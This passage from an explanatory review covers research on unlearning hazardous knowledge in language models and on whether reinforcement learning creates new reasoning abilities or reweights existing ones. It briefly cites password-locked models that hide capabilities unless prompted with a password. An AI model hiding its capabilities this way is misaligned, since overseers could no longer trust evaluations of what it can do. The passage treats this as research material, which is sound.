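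The filtered models lacked the relevant facts but could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing them. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering from such passages too, until further fine-tuning removed that protection.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the last stage of pretraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology and better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A higher score on such a test after retraining may not mean that knowledge has returned.

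### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

Filtering requires developers to identify the unwanted material before pretraining, but distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's output probabilities, can be applied later. In Lee and colleagues' English and Korean experiments, training a network to imitate the English-only model slowed relearning only when that network was new, rather than the old bilingual one. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model but kept addition and subtraction.

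An English-only model is not available in practice, so the researchers replaced it with models that had undergone gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes outputs on the data to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. New networks trained to imitate these models relearned the forgotten ability much more slowly than the models they imitated. In some cases, they were nearly as slow as networks trained on filtered data.

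The likely reason is that the hidden knowledge remains in the unlearned model's weights but barely affects its outputs, so a new network has little chance to learn it. The quality of the first step still matters. RMU worked less well in arithmetic, where the unlearned model scored 62% on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method.

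Rupa and Andy's results fit this explanation. They took a network that had memorised secrets and trained it to imitate one that had not. It stopped reciting the secrets, but their probe still scored 92% on it, compared with at most 66% on the network it imitated.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

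(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old network to discard. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the extra training. This gradual rise is what one would expect if the hidden knowledge was spread through the weights and the damage destroyed more and more of it.

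At its strongest, the method produced a network that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from small models.

On Gemma 2 2B, a larger public model, the method also slowed the relearning of dangerous knowledge. But it reduced general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average and was not clearly better than other robust methods. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

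## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or raises the odds of old ones

If fine-tuning only shifts the odds among existing capabilities, the base model should already produce correct answers, though rarely, to the problems a fine-tuned model learns to solve. Researchers usually test this prediction with reinforcement learning on mathematics, because a program can check the answers and the gains are often large.

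Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two positions from 2025. Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve.

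### Counting attempts

Both sides rely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If its success rate is one in a million, the chance in 64 attempts is 0.006%, and the model needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance, so a correct answer is possible but out of practical reach.

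The optimal policy under a KL penalty could make a right answer common whether its initial probability is 1% or one in a million, but the model has to produce the answer before training can reward it. With eight samples per group, about one group in 13 contains a right answer in the first case, and about one in 125,000 does in the second.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

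1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that include a correct one. If one answer in 64 is right, for example, an eighth of the groups of eight include it.

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't distinguish how many problems a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. One model might solve the same 30% of problems every time and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. Both score 30% on one attempt, but if a problem counts as solved when any of 64 attempts succeeds, the first still scores 30% and the second almost 100%. If reinforcement learning only shifts the odds of solutions the base model can already produce, the trained model should lead on one attempt and the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. If the trained model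 still leads after many attempts, that suggests it has gained new abilities.

This test can be wrong in two ways. A base model that fails 64 times may still be able to solve the problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all 64 about half the time. The base model can also reach a right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts.

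### Gains already within reach

Du and colleagues studied 29 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. They had the base model attempt each problem 64 times.

| Attempts | Problems the base model solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

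The base model solved all 29 problems, as the reweighting view predicts. But most of these problems were not very hard for it. Du and colleagues had counted a problem as wrong if the base model failed when it always chose its most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, it got nearly a quarter of the answers right on the first attempt. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

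Some of the apparent gain in mathematics from reinforcement learning comes from presentation. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the right answer inside a particular marker. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the activity of the base model and all its later versions, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout training. The features that became more active responded mainly to paragraph breaks, new steps, arithmetic operators and mathematical formatting. Adding these features' directions to the base model's activity had much the same effect as reinforcement learning.

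| Model | Right answer, required format | Right answer, any format | Required format, any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Accuracy more than tripled under the scoring used for the reward, but it rose by only about three points, which is within the margin of error, when the scoring ignored format.

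Prompts can also produce part of the gain. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, a harder set, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the way to the trained model's 61.4%.

### A few choices in each response

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared base and trained models token by token. They had the base models answer the MATH-500 problems and checked, at every position, which token the trained version would have preferred. In four pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the preferences differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the base model was unsure what to write next, and the trained model's choice was, on average, close to the base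 model's second choice.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already favours. They write that the trained models never preferred a token outside the base model's top five, but they counted such tokens at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The upper figure is about one token in 800, and a single token can change the direction of a solution.

Their main intervention is weaker evidence than it seems. They replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. But both models always chose their most likely token, so a response that follows the trained model at every disagreement is almost the same as the trained model's own response.

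*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran a more informative version. It used the trained model's top token wherever that differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. About 96% of the tokens came from the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows results on 120 AIME problems.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
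|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain on a single attempt. The trained model began nearly every response with "Alright", and that opening alone accounted for 35% of the gain. The third row shows that the base model gained little from using its own most likely token, so the trained model's specific tokens mattered.

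These choices were hard to imitate with a simple rule. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times. Three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up about 2%.

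The two studies describe much the same finding in opposite terms. Akgül and colleagues stress that the base model already ranked the borrowed tokens highly, while Zhang and colleagues call them decisions "the base model would not make". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a token can be a plausible second choice that the base model seldom picks.

Small changes of this kind can add up to something that looks like a new ability. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, the base model makes each one correctly a quarter of the time, and there is no other route to the answer. The model will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each choice to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. Training has only raised the odds of choices the base model already made some of the time, but the model can now usually solve the problem within a few attempts.

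Most of the AIME problems don't seem to have been like this. Within 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of them and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model's lead had disappeared. But the trained model's responses were less varied, with 3.2 different openings in every 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for the base model. It may have gained access to some solutions and lost access to others, and pass@k would show only the net effect.

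The combined method kept more of the base model's variety and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. This was clearly more than the trained model solved, but the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not establish that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

Akgül and colleagues also tried to get the gain with very little training. They sampled 20 answers to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved, then trained a small adapter to favour the choices that led to right answers over those that led to wrong ones. They did this only where the base model was uncertain and kept its behaviour the same elsewhere. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics tests rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, at an estimated cost of $5. Two versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at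 estimated costs of $600 and $6,300.

Fifty problems are unlikely to teach the mathematics needed for all six tests, so this is good evidence that much of the ability was already there. It is weaker evidence for Akgül and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because their method also rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. It differs mainly in using a fixed set of answers sampled before training.

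### Why sharpening falls short

If a base model can already produce the right answers, making its likely responses even more likely might be enough to improve its accuracy. Sharpening does this by raising each response's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling the results to sum to one. It uses no information about which answers are right.

Suppose a model gives a right response 20% of the time and a particular wrong response 50% of the time, so the wrong response is 2.5 times as likely. Sharpening with α = 4 raises that ratio to the fourth power, which makes the wrong response about 39 times as likely. Sharpening therefore helps when the model's most likely response is right and hurts when it is wrong. Training with a reward for correct answers can instead make the right response more likely than the wrong one.

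*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two approaches in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It used the same reinforcement learning procedure for both and changed only the reward. For sharpening, the reward was the base model's log-probability for the response. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's accuracy on one attempt in the AIME and HMMT competitions.

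| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Sharpening, stopped at its best point | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
| Sharpening, full length | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Reward for right answers, full length | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

Sharpening collapsed even though training kept increasing its reward. Mittal and colleagues trace this to response length. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so short responses tend to score higher. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response about 0.003%. The optimum is therefore to give brief answers rather than worked solutions. Most of the collapse disappeared when the researchers trained with responses of a fixed length.

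Zhang and colleagues sharpened the output distribution during sampling, without further training. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models, but it gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening alone can't explain the gains from rewards. This is compatible with reweighting, because a reward can raise the odds of right answers that the base model already gives, but less often than wrong ones.

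Their results also show why a higher pass@k doesn't always mean new ability. On AIME 2024, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 45.6% to 66.7% with the reward, and to 60.0% with sharpening stopped early. Sharpening used no information about right answers that could have taught the model new mathematics. It did shorten the responses, which may have raised the score by letting more of them reach an answer before the length limit.

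### Agents that search

A mathematics problem includes all the information a model needs. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern changes when a model has to look things up. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool on the same 200 questions, one by imitating expert searches and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers.

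Some test questions required comparing two things that the model could look up separately. In others, called bridge questions, the second search depended on the result of the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director. The test also included mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

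| Questions | Base model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On bridge questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the base model on a single attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%). It moved ahead after about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. This is the opposite of what happened with the AIME problems. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

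Five gains and one loss are weak evidence for that claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The mathematics problems showed three gains and three losses even though neither kind of training covered mathematics, which gives an idea of how much these counts vary by chance. The evidence that the two kinds of training differ is stronger. Nine bridge questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning, and one only after supervised training.

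The two versions also searched differently. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the base model used an average of 40.1 different search sequences, the model trained with reinforcement learning used 45.5, and the supervised model used 14.7. Of the supervised model's sequences, 97.7% never appeared in the base model's attempts. Zhai and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning reweighted the existing strategies, while supervised training replaced them with a narrower set.

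Of the sequences produced by the model trained with reinforcement learning, 83.9% were absent from the base model's attempts, but it isn't clear how much of this difference comes from training. A base model that seldom repeats itself would also produce many new sequences in a second set of 64 attempts. Without comparing two such sets from the base model, we can't tell whether training replaced old sequences with new ones or the difference reflects ordinary variation between samples.

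Zhai and colleagues describe their result as both reweighting and an expansion of capability. Both descriptions can be true if the base model already used the successful strategies but too rarely to reach the answer in 64 attempts.

### Longer training and harder problems

Short training runs may miss slower gains. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct seemed to stop improving because the learning rate had fallen. After they trained it for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model, so better formatting can't explain the gain.

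This gain in accuracy could still come from reweighting, because it was measured on one attempt per problem. Du and colleagues' test with 64 attempts used a different model, so it doesn't show whether the base model here could already solve the newly solved problems.

Some features seem to support the calculations themselves. Removing them from a trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than a point. But activating the same features in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a gain of roughly 34. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote, but their activity faded in the base model. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped the model sustain a computation, which activating the features by a constant amount could not reproduce.

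Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use problems so hard that every sampled answer is wrong. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such problems usable. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, then chose ten problems it barely solved and ten it just failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then used reinforcement learning on a wider set of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

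Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed on 538 problems, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. Another 38 problems that the base models had solved became unsolved.

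This is the largest reported increase in the range of problems a model can solve among these studies, but reinforcement learning did not produce it alone. The teacher's solutions gave the model new information, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effect from the effects of the rewards or the choice of problems.

The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. With 256 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems, no better than blind guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 63.7% of the problems from the same two years with the same number of attempts. Many responses in the curriculum study may have reached the length limit or lacked a readable answer. If so, the base model could already solve some of the newly solved problems under other conditions, and training taught it to finish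 its answers.

### Four degrees of reach

In May 2026, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposed treating the question as one of degree rather than yes or no. It defines a model's accessible support as the behaviours the model can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within this range more reliable, and creation extends the range. The paper then distinguishes four regimes.

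| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common in ordinary samples, with good examples available | Make it more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but appears if the model makes enough attempts | Find the successes and make them more likely |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Depends on a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | Add search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps |
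| Unsupported | Has no probability at all | Supply new information or change the model |

The training algorithm does not determine whether fine-tuning adds abilities or raises the odds of old ones. Reinforcement learning may only raise the odds of answers the model already gives, while supervised training on a stronger model's solutions may teach it something new. A comparison of the two methods therefore means little unless it accounts for where the training examples came from.

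The 29 GSM8K problems belong in the first two regimes. The imaginary problem with ten choices belongs in the third if the model gets a reward only for the final answer, since it would succeed once in a million attempts. If it got feedback after every choice, it would find a right one in about four tries and could learn the choices one by one. The curriculum study also goes beyond tail reweighting to the extent that the teacher's solutions provided steps the model could not find on its own.

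The borders between the regimes depend on how many responses someone samples. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, someone who samples 64 responses would almost certainly miss it, but someone who samples a million has a 63% chance of finding it. Ordinary language models can approach the fourth regime but never reach it, because they give some probability to every sequence of tokens. The proposal contains no experiments and no single method for measuring the borders.

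A network may also be able to carry out a computation on some inputs even if the solutions it would produce are outside its accessible support under the usual prompts. For example, sampling from Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models without the password would miss some solutions, even though the capability was intact. A base model's failure in hundreds of attempts therefore can't show that reinforcement learning built a capability from nothing, because the training might have uncovered one that the usual prompts did not trigger.

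### Beyond small models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with no more than 8 billion parameters, trained for at most a few thousand steps and tested mainly on school or competition mathematics, so it does not establish a limit on what frontier systems can do. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The same month, they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026).

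The proofs don't settle the debate about reinforcement learning either, because a finished proof doesn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, from rewards or from search while the system was working on the problem. To separate these, researchers would need to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts.
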